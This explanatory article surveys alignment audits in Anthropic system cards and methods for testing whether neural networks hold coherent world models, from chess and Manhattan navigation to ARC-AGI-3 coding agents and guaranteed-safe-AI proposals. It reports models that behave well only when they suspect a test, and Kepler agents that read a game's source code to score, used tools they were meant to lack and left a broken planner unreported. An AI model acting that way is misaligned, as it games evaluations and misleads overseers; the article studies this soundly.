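Developers publish a system card with a new model to describe its abilities and the results of safety tests. Anthropic's February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that the company tried activation oracles, sparse autoencoder features and attribution graphs (which trace how internal features contribute to an output) as practical tools in its alignment assessment, the search for unwanted aims and habits. An earlier edition of Anthropic's card also lists white-box comparisons between models, and behavioural audits in which the researchers inhibited the model's internal representations of being evaluated. An ordinary audit will give too favourable a picture of a model that behaves well only when the situation suggests a test.

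By July, Anthropic had described Claude Opus 5 in the model's card as its most aligned model so far on its automated behavioural audit. The score compares models on the behaviours the audit looks for, but it does not measure what share of hidden behaviours the audit would find. AuditBench is meant to measure that share.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) relies partly on these audits. It distinguishes severe misalignment that pervades a model's behaviour from misalignment that depends on context. It calls undetected pervasive misalignment "very unlikely" on four grounds: the alignment assessment, experience with earlier models, experiments with training processes designed to produce misalignment, and the particular way the company trained its current models. For context-dependent misalignment, the report claims only that the expected harm is low, and it relies partly on monitoring and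 other safeguards to limit the damage.

In the September card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic repeated its overall verdict that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment is low, referring to the August report for the reasons. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agrees with the same rating for a later model, but complains that the company gathers a great deal of data and then decides by impression. The August report also includes a review by Claude, which is a weaker check than a review by independent people because language models often make the same mistakes as one another.

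Among other limits, Anthropic states that models may recognise tests more often than it believes, and that some forms of context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find, and more harmful, than it expects. The AuditBench model that flattered only Anthropic's researchers is a mild example of such dependence on context, and an agent that could only chat with the model rarely found the behaviour.

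## Testing whether a trained network holds a coherent world model

Auditors look for particular behaviours, such as flattering one company's staff. Testers can also examine whether a network's answers fit together. If the answers all follow from one consistent description of the subject, that description helps testers predict what the network will do in new cases. The answers may instead come from separate habits, each of which may have its own hidden assumption.

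### States, mappings and rules of change

A world model consists of a set of states, a mapping from inputs to states, and rules for how states change. In a model of a city's streets, each state is a junction. The mapping gives the junction reached by following a list of turns from a starting point, and the rules give the junction that each further turn leads to.

An implicit world model is one a network may have formed internally, so people have to infer it by testing the network. People can read, run and check an explicit world model separately from the system that uses it. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) uses "explicit" more broadly, for any system that simulates future states. A simulator made of parameters people can't read is still implicit under the narrower definition used here.

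*Why We Need World Models for AGI* (2026) points out that language models learn probabilities for sequences of tokens, while a world model describes how the states behind those sequences change. A network can predict tokens accurately without having learned how those states change.

Suppose the routes "north, east" and "east, north" lead from the same corner to the same junction, where a driver may continue north or east. A network allows both turns after the first route but only north after the second. Every turn it allows is legal, so a test that checks only whether its next turns are legal finds no error. But a network with a coherent map would allow the same turns after both routes, because the driver is in the same place. If roadworks close the street to the north, this network can still direct a driver who came by the first route, but not one who came by the second.

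### Reading a board from the activations

Early work used board games because a tester can compute the true state after any sequence of moves. In 2022, Shubham Toshniwal and colleagues trained networks on chess moves, and in 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues did the same with Othello, a game of placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. The networks received only lists of moves, without the board or the rules, yet they learned to choose legal moves nearly every time.

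To find out whether such a network keeps track of the board, researchers train a probe on its activations. In chess, the probe sorts each of the 64 squares into 13 classes, one for each type of piece in each colour and one for an empty square. According to *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (Balogh and Jelasity, 2026), Li's group and others argued that the boards they had read from Othello networks influenced the networks' moves. A later analysis, with the phrase "bag of heuristics" in its title, found that the Othello network's model was fragmented.

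A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about the board, but the part of the network that chooses the next move may ignore this information or use it only in some positions. Correctly identified empty squares can also inflate a probe's accuracy. For a chess network trained on 16 million games from the website Lichess, Balogh and Jelasity's probe was right on 97% of squares, but on only 92% when they left out those empty squares.

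### Street navigation in Manhattan

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested networks' behaviour instead of their activations. They turned New York taxi rides into lists of directions through a map of Manhattan with 4,580 junctions and 9,846 streets. They trained one network on shortest routes, another on routes that were shortest after they randomly changed the street lengths to imitate traffic, and a third on random walks through the streets.

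All three networks seemed to have learned the map. They produced valid routes 96% to 99% of the time for pairs of starting points and destinations that were not in the training data. The first network found the shortest route in 97% of cases.

Vafa and colleagues use a version of Connect Four to show why legal next moves are weak evidence of a coherent world model. The board has seven columns and 1,000 rows, and the only rule is that players may not add a disc to a full column. A program that picks columns at random, with no record of the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions. The missing record causes errors only once a column is full, which may be hundreds of moves away.

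Their tests therefore compare longer continuations. They treat the city as a deterministic finite automaton, a finite set of states with a fixed rule for moving between them. Each state is the current junction together with the destination. By the Myhill–Nerode theorem, if an automaton has no redundant states, then for any two of its states, some continuation is valid from one but not from the other.

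The compression test takes two routes to the same state. It samples 30 continuations that the network might produce after the first route and checks whether the network would also accept them after the second. The network accepts a continuation if it gives every turn in it a probability above 1%. The pair of routes fails if the network rejects any of the 30 continuations.

The distinction test takes routes to two different states and considers continuations that are valid from one state but not the other. Recall is the share of these continuations that the network accepts only from the correct state. The network also treats some continuations as valid from only one state, and precision is the share of these for which it is right. Both the distinction and compression tests are necessary, because a program that accepts every continuation passes every compression test but cannot distinguish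 any states.

| Training routes | Legal next turn | Junction read by probe | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest with traffic | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The compression test is strict. If each of the 30 continuations had 50 turns and the network made an inconsistent judgement on one turn in 2,000, it would pass only about 47% of the time. The 0.50 for random walks could therefore come from rare inconsistencies, which is consistent with this network's 100% score when the researchers compared only single next turns.

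A second experiment makes that charitable reading less plausible. Vafa and colleagues generated 6,400 routes between randomly chosen points from each network and drew the map that the routes implied, adding a false street only when a route needed one to be valid. Even the map from the network trained on random walks had streets that ran in impossible directions or would have to pass over other streets. About 20% of that network's routes were invalid in this experiment. When the researchers put random errors into the same share of true routes, the resulting map stayed much closer to the real map of Manhattan, so the network's mistakes were not just random errors.

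They then introduced detours. At each turn, with a certain probability, they replaced the network's choice with a random legal one and let the network continue from there. A route to the destination always remained available. The table shows the share of valid routes.

| Training routes | No detours | 1% of turns | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
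| Shortest with traffic | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Random walks | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.74 |

The shortest routes averaged about 40 turns, so with a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, about a third of them would include one. Validity fell by almost as much, which suggests that a single detour was usually enough to make the first network fail. Its hidden assumption was that the driver would always be on an efficient route. This was true of every held-out route, because those were shortest routes too.

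MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding*, a news article about the study, says that detours caused all the navigation models to fail. That is too strong for the third network, which coped with detours at half of its turns. According to the article, this network probably did better because random data include the poor choices that experts avoid, exposing a network to more of what is possible.

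Vafa and colleagues found the same contrast in two of Li's Othello networks, which had looked about equally good on legal moves and board probes. The one trained on championship games scored 0.00 on compression, and the one trained on artificial games scored 0.98. With random changes to 10% of moves, the first completed a valid game 5% of the time and the second 97%.

They also gave language models seating puzzles with three people and three seats, where a state is the set of arrangements the clues still allow. GPT-4 solved every puzzle with a complete set of clues. But it scored only 0.21 on compression, meaning it often accepted a further clue after one set of statements and rejected it after another set with the same meaning. The eight models, all from 2024 or earlier, scored between 0.08 and 0.53.

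### The inductive bias probe

These tests examine a network on the task it learned. Developers often adapt a large pretrained network to new tasks, in the hope that it has learned something general about its subject. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, test this with an inductive bias probe, which looks at the rules a network tends to learn from a few examples. Despite its name, it does not read activations. With a finite number of states, it works as follows:

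1. The tester postulates a world model, with a set of states and a mapping φ from inputs to states.
2. She gives each state a random label, 0 or 1, and builds a small set of labelled inputs. Inputs that lead to the same state always get the same label.
3. She fine-tunes a copy of the network on this set and records its predictions for other inputs.
4. She repeats the second and third steps many times with new random labels. (Vafa and colleagues used 100 sets of 100 examples.)
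5. She compares the predictions for pairs of inputs across all the copies.

Suppose one set gives the label 1 to the route "north, east". A network that extrapolates from the junction should also give 1 to "east, north", although the label is arbitrary. Two scores measure this, where m(x) is a fine-tuned copy's prediction for input x:

respecting state = P(m(x) = m(x′), given φ(x) = φ(x′))

distinguishing state = 1 − P(m(x) = m(x′), given φ(x) ≠ φ(x′))

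The examples do not determine the labels of states absent from them, so the probe does not count right answers. Both scores are rescaled so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

On Othello, a pretrained transformer (the type of network behind most language models) predicted legal moves 99.9% of the time but scored 0.70 for respecting the board and 0.62 for distinguishing boards. A transformer with no pretraining scored 0.71 and 0.84. Pretraining still raised accuracy from 75% to 96% when both networks were fine-tuned to predict which colour had more discs on the board. Across the networks tested, better probe scores went with better results on such tasks, with correlations from 0.46 to 0.97.

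### Orbits without gravity

Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits accurately in the 17th century, and Isaac Newton later explained them with a law of gravitation that also applies to other problems. In the study's main experiment, Vafa and colleagues trained a 109-million-parameter transformer on ten million simulated sequences of planets' positions around a sun. Its predictions for solar systems it had not seen accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position.

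The postulated state was the planets' masses, relative positions and relative velocities, which determine their later motion in Newton's mechanics. The researchers fine-tuned the network on 100 small data sets whose outputs were simple functions of this state. They compared its predictions with those of an "oracle", a simple model given the true state. The network often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states, and different predictions for orbits in similar states.

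They then fine-tuned it to predict gravitational force, which is proportional to m₁m₂/r² for two bodies of masses m₁ and m₂ at a distance r. For our solar system, they gave the network the true force at 1% of the observations, and it predicted the rest poorly. In a larger test, they used symbolic regression, a search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to find the law implied by the network's predictions. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which leaves out distance. The oracle's predictions gave Newton's law all five times.

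The comparison with the oracle is somewhat unfair because the oracle received the masses directly, while the network could predict orbits without learning them, since a planet's mass has almost no effect on its path around a much heavier sun. The researchers partly dealt with this by including two force values from each test system in the training data, which left only the distance to account for. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose motions reveal the masses. That network's implied law, m₁/eʳ, was also wrong.

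In a smaller test covering only five solar systems, three language models from 2025 (OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) were given 450 positions of a planet and the force at ten of them, without being told that the numbers were forces. Most of their predictions were poor too, although the training data for all three presumably included Newton's law.

### Legal chess games that lead to illegal moves

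Balogh and Jelasity set a simpler requirement, calling a network sound if it chooses a legal move after every legal sequence of moves that leaves one available. A single counterexample disproves soundness, so they searched for counterexamples in 24 networks that shared one design but differed in their training games and objectives.

The strongest adversary plays white against the network. At each turn, it picks the legal move after which the network gives the highest probability to any single illegal reply. The network then plays its most probable move. Because white plays only legal moves, any illegal move is the network's error.

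The researchers started 1,000 games from ten-move openings in each network's training data. The table covers three networks trained to predict the next token.

| Training games | Legal moves in ordinary games | Failures against random moves | Failures against the adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 random | 96.3% | 95% | 99.6% |
| 10 million random | 99.9% | 67% | 97% |
| 16 million from Lichess | 99.9% | 11% | 38–39% |

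None of the 24 networks was sound. A false claim that the game was over also counted as a failure, and such claims made up about half of the adversary's successes against the network trained on ten million random games. The Lichess network's unrounded legal-move rate was 99.85%, or one error in about 670 moves, so some counterexamples were bound to exist. The search shows how easily legal play can reach them.

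The Lichess network looked the most reliable, but it had an advantage because people who play well tend to reach familiar positions. When the games began with random legal moves instead, the adversary succeeded in 67% of games after ten moves by each player and 86% after thirty. Many networks also became unreliable as soon as a game passed 150 moves, the length of the longest games in their training data, although the pieces still move the same way in longer games.

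This study also examined board probes. One version of the Lichess network was trained together with its probe, which then read the pieces almost perfectly, but the adversary still succeeded in about 35% of games. Another adversary chose moves to maximize the probe's errors in reading the board, and it caused fewer failures than random moves did. Only 2% of the illegal moves it caused would have been legal on the board that the probe read. The correct information was usually in the activations when the network produced an illegal move. However, the probes read only the last layer, so an earlier layer might still make some use of a board.

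### The objection that the tester chose the wrong world model

All of these tests compare a network with a world model that the tester supplies. A network might organise its subject differently and still do its job well, and a low score would then reflect the tester's choice of states. Vafa and colleagues acknowledge in the 2025 paper that having to specify the world model is a limitation, and they found evidence that their Othello networks did organise the game differently. The networks were more likely to confuse two boards if the same moves were legal on both. When one network was fine-tuned to output the board itself, it often got squares wrong but still produced a board with the right set of legal moves, and its original task of choosing legal moves required little more than that.

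This objection has little force against the chess test, because whether a move is legal doesn't depend on how the network represents the board. The navigation study similarly includes a proof that if a network allows exactly the legal next turns after every valid sequence, it also allows exactly the valid routes. Such a network would pass any compression or distinction test, however it is organised internally.

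In practice, though, the distinction test can penalise a network that has an accurate map. If a network had every street mapped but produced only the shortest routes, it would give legal but wasteful turns a probability below 1%, and the test would score it as if its map omitted those turns. This may account for some of the low recall of the two shortest-route networks. Their poor compression scores are harder to explain this way, because the shortest way from a junction to a destination does not depend on how the driver reached the junction.

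The objection is strongest against the inductive bias probe. Differences in notation don't affect the probe, since it depends only on whether two inputs lead to the same state. But a network can group inputs in another way that is good enough for its original task, as the Othello networks seem to have done. A low score then shows that the network does not extrapolate from the postulated states, which matters to anyone who wants to use it for new tasks that depend on those states. In the orbital experiment, the lack of a single law across samples is also evidence that the network had not found a different but equally general physics.

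### What a pass and a failure establish

A single illegal move in a legal game proves that the network is not sound. It does not show how often the network will fail in ordinary use, or whether the error lies in its representation of the board, the rules or the record of the game. A failed compression test shows that the network treated two routes to the same place differently at the chosen probability threshold. A low score on the inductive bias probe depends more on the test setup, because it describes the network after a particular kind of fine-tuning on a particular set of small tasks.

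Whether a network passes depends on the adversary used to test it. The adversary that attacked the board probe made the ordinary Lichess network fail in only about 6% of games, so a tester who used it alone would have greatly overestimated the network's reliability. Even if the strongest adversary never succeeded in 1,000 games, the tester could conclude with 95% confidence only that it succeeds in fewer than about 0.3% of games from the same kind of opening. Random openings could still give a different result.

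High compression and distinction scores together are good evidence that a network tracks the right states over the sequences tested, and the detour results for Othello support this. A high score on the inductive bias probe suggests that the network will also use those states when it learns something new. But all of these tests require someone to have specified the states, and most also require the rules. Chess and street maps come with such a specification, but someone would have to write one for the progression of a knee disease.

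## World models written in a form people can read

An explicit world model is a written description of a subject's states and rules, and writing one requires stating some assumptions. Language models can now write such models as computer programs. Researchers have begun to measure how accurate these programs are and whether systems perform better with them. Some have also proposed using explicit world models as the basis for safety guarantees.

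### Simulators, graphs and programs

The variables in an explicit world model are named after things in the world. Three models of a braking car show how far people can read, run and check different kinds of model.

A learned latent simulator is a neural network trained on recordings of driving. It represents the current situation as a long list of numbers and uses that list to compute the one for the next moment. Engineers can run the simulator and compare its predictions with real drives. But each number need not stand for anything specific, so nobody can look up what the simulator assumes about the road.

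A causal graph consists of named variables joined by arrows from causes to effects. Arrows from "rain" to "grip" and from "grip" to "stopping distance" show that stopping distance depends on grip, which depends on rain. A computer can't predict a stopping distance from the arrows alone. Somebody first has to add an equation or a table of probabilities for each variable.

People can read a world model written as a program, and a computer can run it. Suppose a program sets the grip μ to 0.7 on a dry road and 0.4 on a wet one, and computes the stopping distance at speed v as v²/(2μg), where g is 9.81 m/s². At 20 metres per second, the distance is 29 metres on a dry road and 51 on a wet one. A reader can check the formula against a textbook and the values of μ against measurements, and can see that the program has no value for ice. But if the program used a neural network to estimate μ from a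 camera image, that part would be as unreadable as the latent simulator.

### How an agent learns a program

Much of the research from 2026 uses ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games. The player sees a 64 × 64 grid of coloured cells and the actions it may take, but has to work out the rules and the goal by acting. Every action counts towards its score.

Rodionov (2026), in *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents*, built an agent that writes its theory of each game as a Python program. The agent is a language model that can edit and run files, and it works in a loop:

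1. It proposes a program that computes the next state from the current state and an action, and draws each state as a grid.
2. A verifier replays the recorded actions in the program and compares the predicted grids with the recorded ones.
3. The verifier reports any mismatch.
4. The agent revises the program. It also simplifies the program from time to time, replacing special cases with shared rules.
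5. A planner searches the program for actions that complete the level. The agent tries them in the real game, and a helper program stops the attempt as soon as the game departs from the prediction.

With OpenAI's GPT-5.5, this agent completed 15 of the 25 public games. With the earlier GPT-5.4, it completed eight.

*Tycho* (Lehmann, Aioanei and Vahdati, 2026) describes a similar system and explains why a program can't read its state from the latest picture alone. If the screen shows only part of a large map, two places may look identical even though moving right from each reveals something different. The program therefore has to start from the first picture and use the recorded actions to keep track of the position and any other hidden facts.

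A program can also mark what the agent has not worked out. Tycho's programs can leave cells of a predicted grid blank, and the verifier reports the share of cells they predict. The share matters because the verifier accepts a prediction of just one cell out of 4,096 if that cell is right. In Rodionov's later experiments, the agent could correct a predicted picture by hand, but the verifier reported each correction as a warning that a rule was probably missing.

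### A program that fits the record and is wrong

Suppose a game has eight squares in a row, with a token on square 1 and the goal on square 8. The agent presses "right" three times, and the token moves to squares 2, 3 and 4. The agent writes the rule "right adds 1 to the position", which reproduces all three recorded transitions. The planner finds that four more presses will reach the goal.

Square 6 is grey, and in this game a grey square sends the token back to the start. No recorded transition involves a grey square, so replaying the record can't expose the error. On the second of the four presses, the program predicts square 6 but the token returns to square 1. Planning often leads to such failures because it sends the agent to places not yet visited.

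The agent can revise its world model after the mismatch, but at least two revisions fit the record: "square 6 sends the token back" and "grey squares send the token back". They predict different outcomes on the next level, where other squares are grey. The agent needs an inductive bias to choose between them, and Rodionov's prompts to replace special cases with shared rules provide one.

In an example from Tycho's developers, a bar in a real ARC-AGI-3 game shows how many moves remain. If the player starts with M moves, then after n moves the bar has 64(M − n)/M cells, rounded to a whole number. The bar has 64 cells at the start and 63 after one move, which fits every M from 43 to 127. If a second move leaves 61 cells, M could still be anything from 43 to 51. A program with M = 51 would match the record but could produce a 50-move plan in a game that ends after 43.

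A missing rule can be harder to find than a wrong number. *Kepler* (Wu, 2026) describes an agent that spent days on the last level of a game called sp80. According to the agent's notes, its program reproduced 4,655 of 4,670 recorded transitions, or 99.7%. The agent attributed the other 15 to the way the game signals that it is over. It reported searching about 410 million candidate arrangements under the program's rules without finding a solution.

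The program lacked a rule for how obstacles deflect a falling stream. The deflection was visible in the animation between moves, but the agent's text records kept only the settled grid after each move and the number of animation frames. After receiving the animation as images, a continuation of the run found the rule and completed the level in 57 actions. Wu doesn't conclude that images were necessary, because the frame counts already contained clues and the later run inherited what the earlier sessions had learned. But comparing settled grids could not directly check what happened between them, so even a perfect match would have left that part of the model untested.

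### Do explicit models improve play?

ARC-AGI-3 scores measure how efficiently an agent plays. A completed level earns 100(h/a)² points, up to 115, where a is the number of actions the agent takes and h is a human baseline. An agent that takes twice as many actions as the baseline earns 25 points. Later levels carry more weight, and the score for a whole game can't exceed 100.

Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, compared four versions of a simpler agent, all of which could write and run code:

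- The textual agent had to keep a written description of the game, but did not have to maintain a program.
- The executable agent also had to maintain a program and a planner, in whatever form it chose.
- The simplification agent had the same task and received repeated prompts to simplify its program.
- The verification agent received those prompts too, along with a fixed layout for its program, helper tools and instructions to reproduce every recorded grid exactly.

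Each agent played the 25 public games once in each of four settings, which combined two OpenAI models with two levels of reasoning effort. The table gives the average scores.

| Model and effort | Textual | Executable | Simplification | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2 | 33.5 | 30.6 | 39.2 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.7 | 44.7 | 53.1 | 53.7 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9 | 51.2 | 58.4 | 65.6 |
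| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.5 | 69.7 | 73.1 | 74.8 |

The choice of model and effort often mattered more than the choice of agent. Requiring a program without the other measures lowered the score in three of the four settings. Simplification raised the score in all but the weakest setting. The verification agent always scored highest, though by as little as 0.6 points. It used 1.8 to 3.3 times as many weighted tokens as the textual agent.

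The experiment tested the verification agent's fixed layout, tools and replay checks only together, so it can't show which of them helped. Chance may also explain some of the smaller differences, since each agent played each game only once per setting. In its best setting overall, the verification agent scored 4.8 on one game, although it scored between 48 and 100 on that game in the other three settings.

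Rodionov then tested updated versions of the textual and verification agents with the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol. At extra-high effort, the verification agent completed all 183 levels and scored 99.0, while the textual agent missed five and scored 92.3. At maximum effort, both completed every level, and the verification agent scored 98.8 and the textual agent 96.0. A strong enough model can therefore complete these games without having to maintain a program. Wu mentions another system, VISTA, which also did not require a program and scored 100 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 by looking at pictures of the game.

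All these results come from public games that predate GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, so the games may have been in the models' training data. The results also measure success at the game, which an agent can achieve without making its assumptions easier to find. People can read the textual agent's description but can't run it to check it against the record.

The Tycho study found that a more accurate program does not necessarily lead to better play. It used Claude Opus 4.8 to compare four ways of deciding when to build or repair the program. When the software automatically called a separate program-building agent after every failed check, the programs reproduced the record much more accurately. But the score was 83.1, compared with 88.5 when the playing agent decided when to ask the builder for help. Each version was run once. Wu reports that overall scores for Kepler varied by roughly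 one or two points, so a five-point gap may be more than chance, though Tycho's scores could vary more.

A program can predict movement accurately and still contain the wrong goal, so Tycho's verifier tests predicted outcomes separately. Repairs can also refine details that don't affect the next decision. But those details may matter later to someone looking for hidden assumptions, so the highest-scoring policy may not produce the most informative model.

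### Programs written from stated rules

The ARC-AGI-3 agents have to discover the rules of a game. In *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models*, Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues (2026) study an easier case in which a person states the rules in plain language and a language model turns them into a program. They accept the program if it has the required form and runs on test cases without breaking an invariant, a condition that must hold in every state, such as that a queue never has a negative length. Optionally, a second language model also compares the program with the stated rules.

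The researchers tested this method on three small simulated worlds, including a hospital queue and a software team's backlog, for which they had written correct programs by hand. The language model's accepted programs matched the correct ones exactly in all 24 test runs of 20 steps. When a language model instead predicted each next state directly, it made at least one error in every run.

If each step of a run has an independent 5% chance of error, only 36% of 20-step runs will be entirely correct. A correct program makes no such errors. The programs also gave the right answer for every test state far outside the ordinary range, while a small neural network trained on 10,000 transitions got none of them right. But the programs had an advantage in this comparison, because the language model could read the rules and the network had to learn them from examples.

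Here, "verified" means only that a program runs and respects the invariants on the test cases, not that its rules are correct. For example, a program that never changes the queue would keep its length from becoming negative, but it would be useless as a model of a hospital. When a weaker language model with 3 billion parameters wrote the programs, every program passed the checks, but none was right in all the cases it distinguished.

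An error in a program can also spread to systems that learn from it. Schwoebel and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on examples from 128 worlds based on List Functions, a set of puzzles about transforming lists. The model solved 40% of the problems in 60 new worlds, compared with 6% after training on deliberately corrupted answers. Six of the eleven researchers work for Quome, the company that makes the software they used, so an independent replication would be useful.

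### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose a larger role for explicit models. Tests can reveal dangerous behaviour, they argue, but can't establish that none remains. They want developers of high-risk systems to provide a quantitative guarantee, and they describe three components for producing one:

- a world model, which describes how the system's outputs affect the world;
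- a safety specification, which defines in mathematical terms which effects are acceptable;
- a verifier, which produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

The guarantee is relative to the model and the specification. Suppose the specification requires a car to stop before it reaches an obstacle, and the world model is the braking program above. A verifier can prove that a car travelling at 20 metres per second will always stop in time if it brakes 55 metres away, because the program's longest stopping distance is 51 metres. On ice with a grip of 0.1, the car would need 204 metres and would hit the obstacle, even though the proof would still be valid.

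A specification can also be wrong. If a car's specification covers only the obstacle ahead, braking so hard that the car behind crashes into it counts as safe. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that words such as "harm" are hard to define mathematically. A simpler measure may match our judgement in ordinary cases but diverge from it once a system optimises for that measure.

To allow for errors in the world model, the proposal replaces the single model with a set or a distribution of models. With a set, the verifier must show that the system is safe under every member. If grip can take any value from 0.1 to 0.7, the car must stay below about 10 metres per second to be sure of stopping within 55 metres. A wider set makes the guarantee more robust but restricts the system more. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using sets for human behaviour, because it may be impossible to write a model of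 people that is both readable and accurate.

With a distribution, each model has a probability. If there is a 90% chance of a dry road, 9.9% of a wet one and 0.1% of ice, a car travelling at 20 metres per second that brakes at 55 metres has a 0.1% chance of failing to stop in time. The proposal includes a similar calculation for errors in the model. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a proof of safety over n steps holds in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = 0.001, this bound is about 90% over 100 steps but only 37% over 1,000. Someone has to justify the value of ε. Neither a set of models nor a distribution over them helps if every model omits the real danger, as happens under misspecification.

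Dalrymple and colleagues rank approaches to world modeling by how much safety each would provide if it worked. At level 0, there is no separate world model, and the assumptions are implicit in the training data and the design. Level 1 uses a trained black-box simulator. At level 2, a machine-learned system generates causal models, and people can test the system by checking whether it rates established scientific models as plausible. At level 3, experts have fully audited the causal models. Level 4 requires a proof that the model is a sound simplification of physical laws. Level 5 needs no world model, because the specification must hold in every possible world.

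Yoshua Bengio, a co-author of the proposal, suggested one route to level 2. Large neural networks would learn to sample from P(T | D), the Bayesian posterior over theories T given the data D. The theories could be structured causal models, and developers could favour those that keep their meaning when translated into ordinary language and back. More computation should bring the samples closer to the true posterior. Bengio later developed this approach into Scientist AI, a proposed system that would explain observations and answer questions without pursuing goals of its own.

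*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) applies sets of world models to agents that continue to learn. It builds on safe policy improvement, a method in which an agent keeps every world model consistent with its data and changes its behaviour only if the change is an improvement under all of them. In the paper's example, a delivery robot trained mainly in a warehouse's central corridor discovers a shortcut. Its learned model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but the robot has never seen the forklifts that use it. The verifier should therefore mark the route as uncertified until the robot has enough data. Delgrange presents this as a research agenda and notes that existing versions of safe policy improvement need a lot of data and do not scale to general environments.

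The 2024 proposal was also more an agenda than a report of results. Its examples range from translating computer code to medical diagnosis. A world model for translating code may need little more than limits on the inputs and on what an attacker can do, while for diagnosis the proposal calls for a model of the human body.

### When a written model exposes an assumption

The argument that explicit models expose hidden assumptions has four premises:

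1. People can read the description.
2. It contains every variable that matters.
3. Perception maps the world onto those variables correctly.
4. The system acts on the description.

If all four are true, the description contains the assumptions behind the system's actions, and a reader who knows the subject can look for false ones.

Readable code helps only if somebody reads or tests it. In Kepler, a naming error made the planner that Wu supplied crash every time an agent called it. The agents wrote their own planners without reporting the problem, and the scores stayed high. The fault remained through five rounds of experiments, although anyone who ran the planner on its own would have found it. Large models written by machines will contain far more code than one planner, so developers who rely on human audits need auditors with the time and knowledge to do them.

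A missing variable is harder to spot than a false statement because there is no line of code to question. But an explicit model, unlike a latent simulator, lists its variables, so readers can compare them with what they know. Someone used to driving in winter would probably ask why the braking program doesn't mention ice, and a warehouse worker might ask about forklifts. A reader who knows no more about the subject than the program's author may still overlook the same omission, and a replay check can't reveal it if the variable doesn't matter in any recorded case.

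A system can also act on something other than its written model. In one early Kepler run, an agent found the source code of the game it was playing, read all 2,172 lines and scored 100 without modelling the game. A clean rerun scored 46.9. Wu later gave six agents a stripped-down version of Kepler to measure how much its tools contributed, but all six found the full tools on the disk and used them, so the contribution remains unmeasured. Even in normal use, Kepler lets an action go ahead when the program crashes or makes no prediction, and logs the action as unverified or with a warning.

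A designer can rely less on the fourth premise by checking every proposed action against the explicit model and blocking any that would break the specification. The system's own reasoning could then remain unreadable, which the guaranteed safe AI proposal allows. But the check would still depend on the other three premises.

### Perception and other assumptions outside the model

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, raise a serious difficulty for the third premise. They follow the tradition of safety engineering in which developers must understand almost completely how a critical system works and how it could cause harm. A self-driving car has an explicit model of the road layout and other road users. Programmers write the code that assembles this model, but neural networks identify the objects in it from camera and laser data. Bloomfield and Rushby argue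 that nobody can guarantee the accuracy of those networks, because people can't analyse them fully and tests cover only a fraction of possible scenes.

A model can therefore misdescribe the current situation even when all its rules are correct. If the camera mistakes black ice for a wet road, the braking program will calculate a braking distance of 51 metres instead of 204. A guard that simulates the car's plan in the same model will repeat the mistake and approve it.

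ARC-AGI-3 largely avoids this problem because agents receive the exact colour of every cell, although in sp80 they can still miss information between frames. Schwoebel and colleagues likewise attribute the remaining error of a correct program to its specification and to perception. They limit their method to worlds whose state people can describe in symbols.

Bloomfield and Rushby recommend guards that do not rely on the main system's model. One such guard is automatic emergency braking, which uses a simple sensor such as radar and a basic model of the vehicle. Engineers can provide strong assurance that it works within narrow limits, such as forward collisions on highways below 80 miles per hour, but it may brake needlessly or cause a rear-end collision. They therefore suggest adding a safety system between the main system and the emergency brake, with its own, perhaps simpler, model. If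 the main system identifies an object as a cardboard box and plans to drive over it, the safety system might treat the object as a possible hazard and change lanes early enough to avoid emergency braking.

The protection such layers provide depends on whether they fail independently. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if two components fail independently, each at most once in n cases, both will fail together at most once in n² cases. For n = 1,000, that is one in a million. Bloomfield and Rushby agree that diverse components are generally more reliable than a single one, but warn that engineers find it difficult to show how much diversity helps in a particular system. Fog, for instance, can impair a camera and a laser scanner at the same time.

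In the longer term, they propose reversing the direction of perception, so that the car predicts its sensor readings from its world model, then adjusts the model to reduce the prediction error. A large error would prompt a slower process to reconsider the situation. This would test the model continuously, but it would catch only errors that change the predicted readings. Black ice can look like a wet road, so a camera might show nothing unusual until the wheels began to slip.

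Jie Zou, a safety researcher at the University of York, makes a different objection in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* (2026), arguing that a model that predicts well may still not justify confidence that a system is safe. A model may learn that collisions are more common in poor visibility, but engineers also need to answer causal questions, such as what would happen if visibility fell during a journey or a sensor began to fail. Zou adds that operating assumptions, safety limits and causal dependencies often remain outside the model, and that perception software, planners, simulators and safety documents may each define acceptable risk differently.

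This objection applies mainly to learned predictive models. A causal graph with equations can represent the effect of a change in visibility, and Zou's group is developing causal world models for this purpose. But an explicit model of traffic does not by itself reveal assumptions in the simulator or the safety documents.

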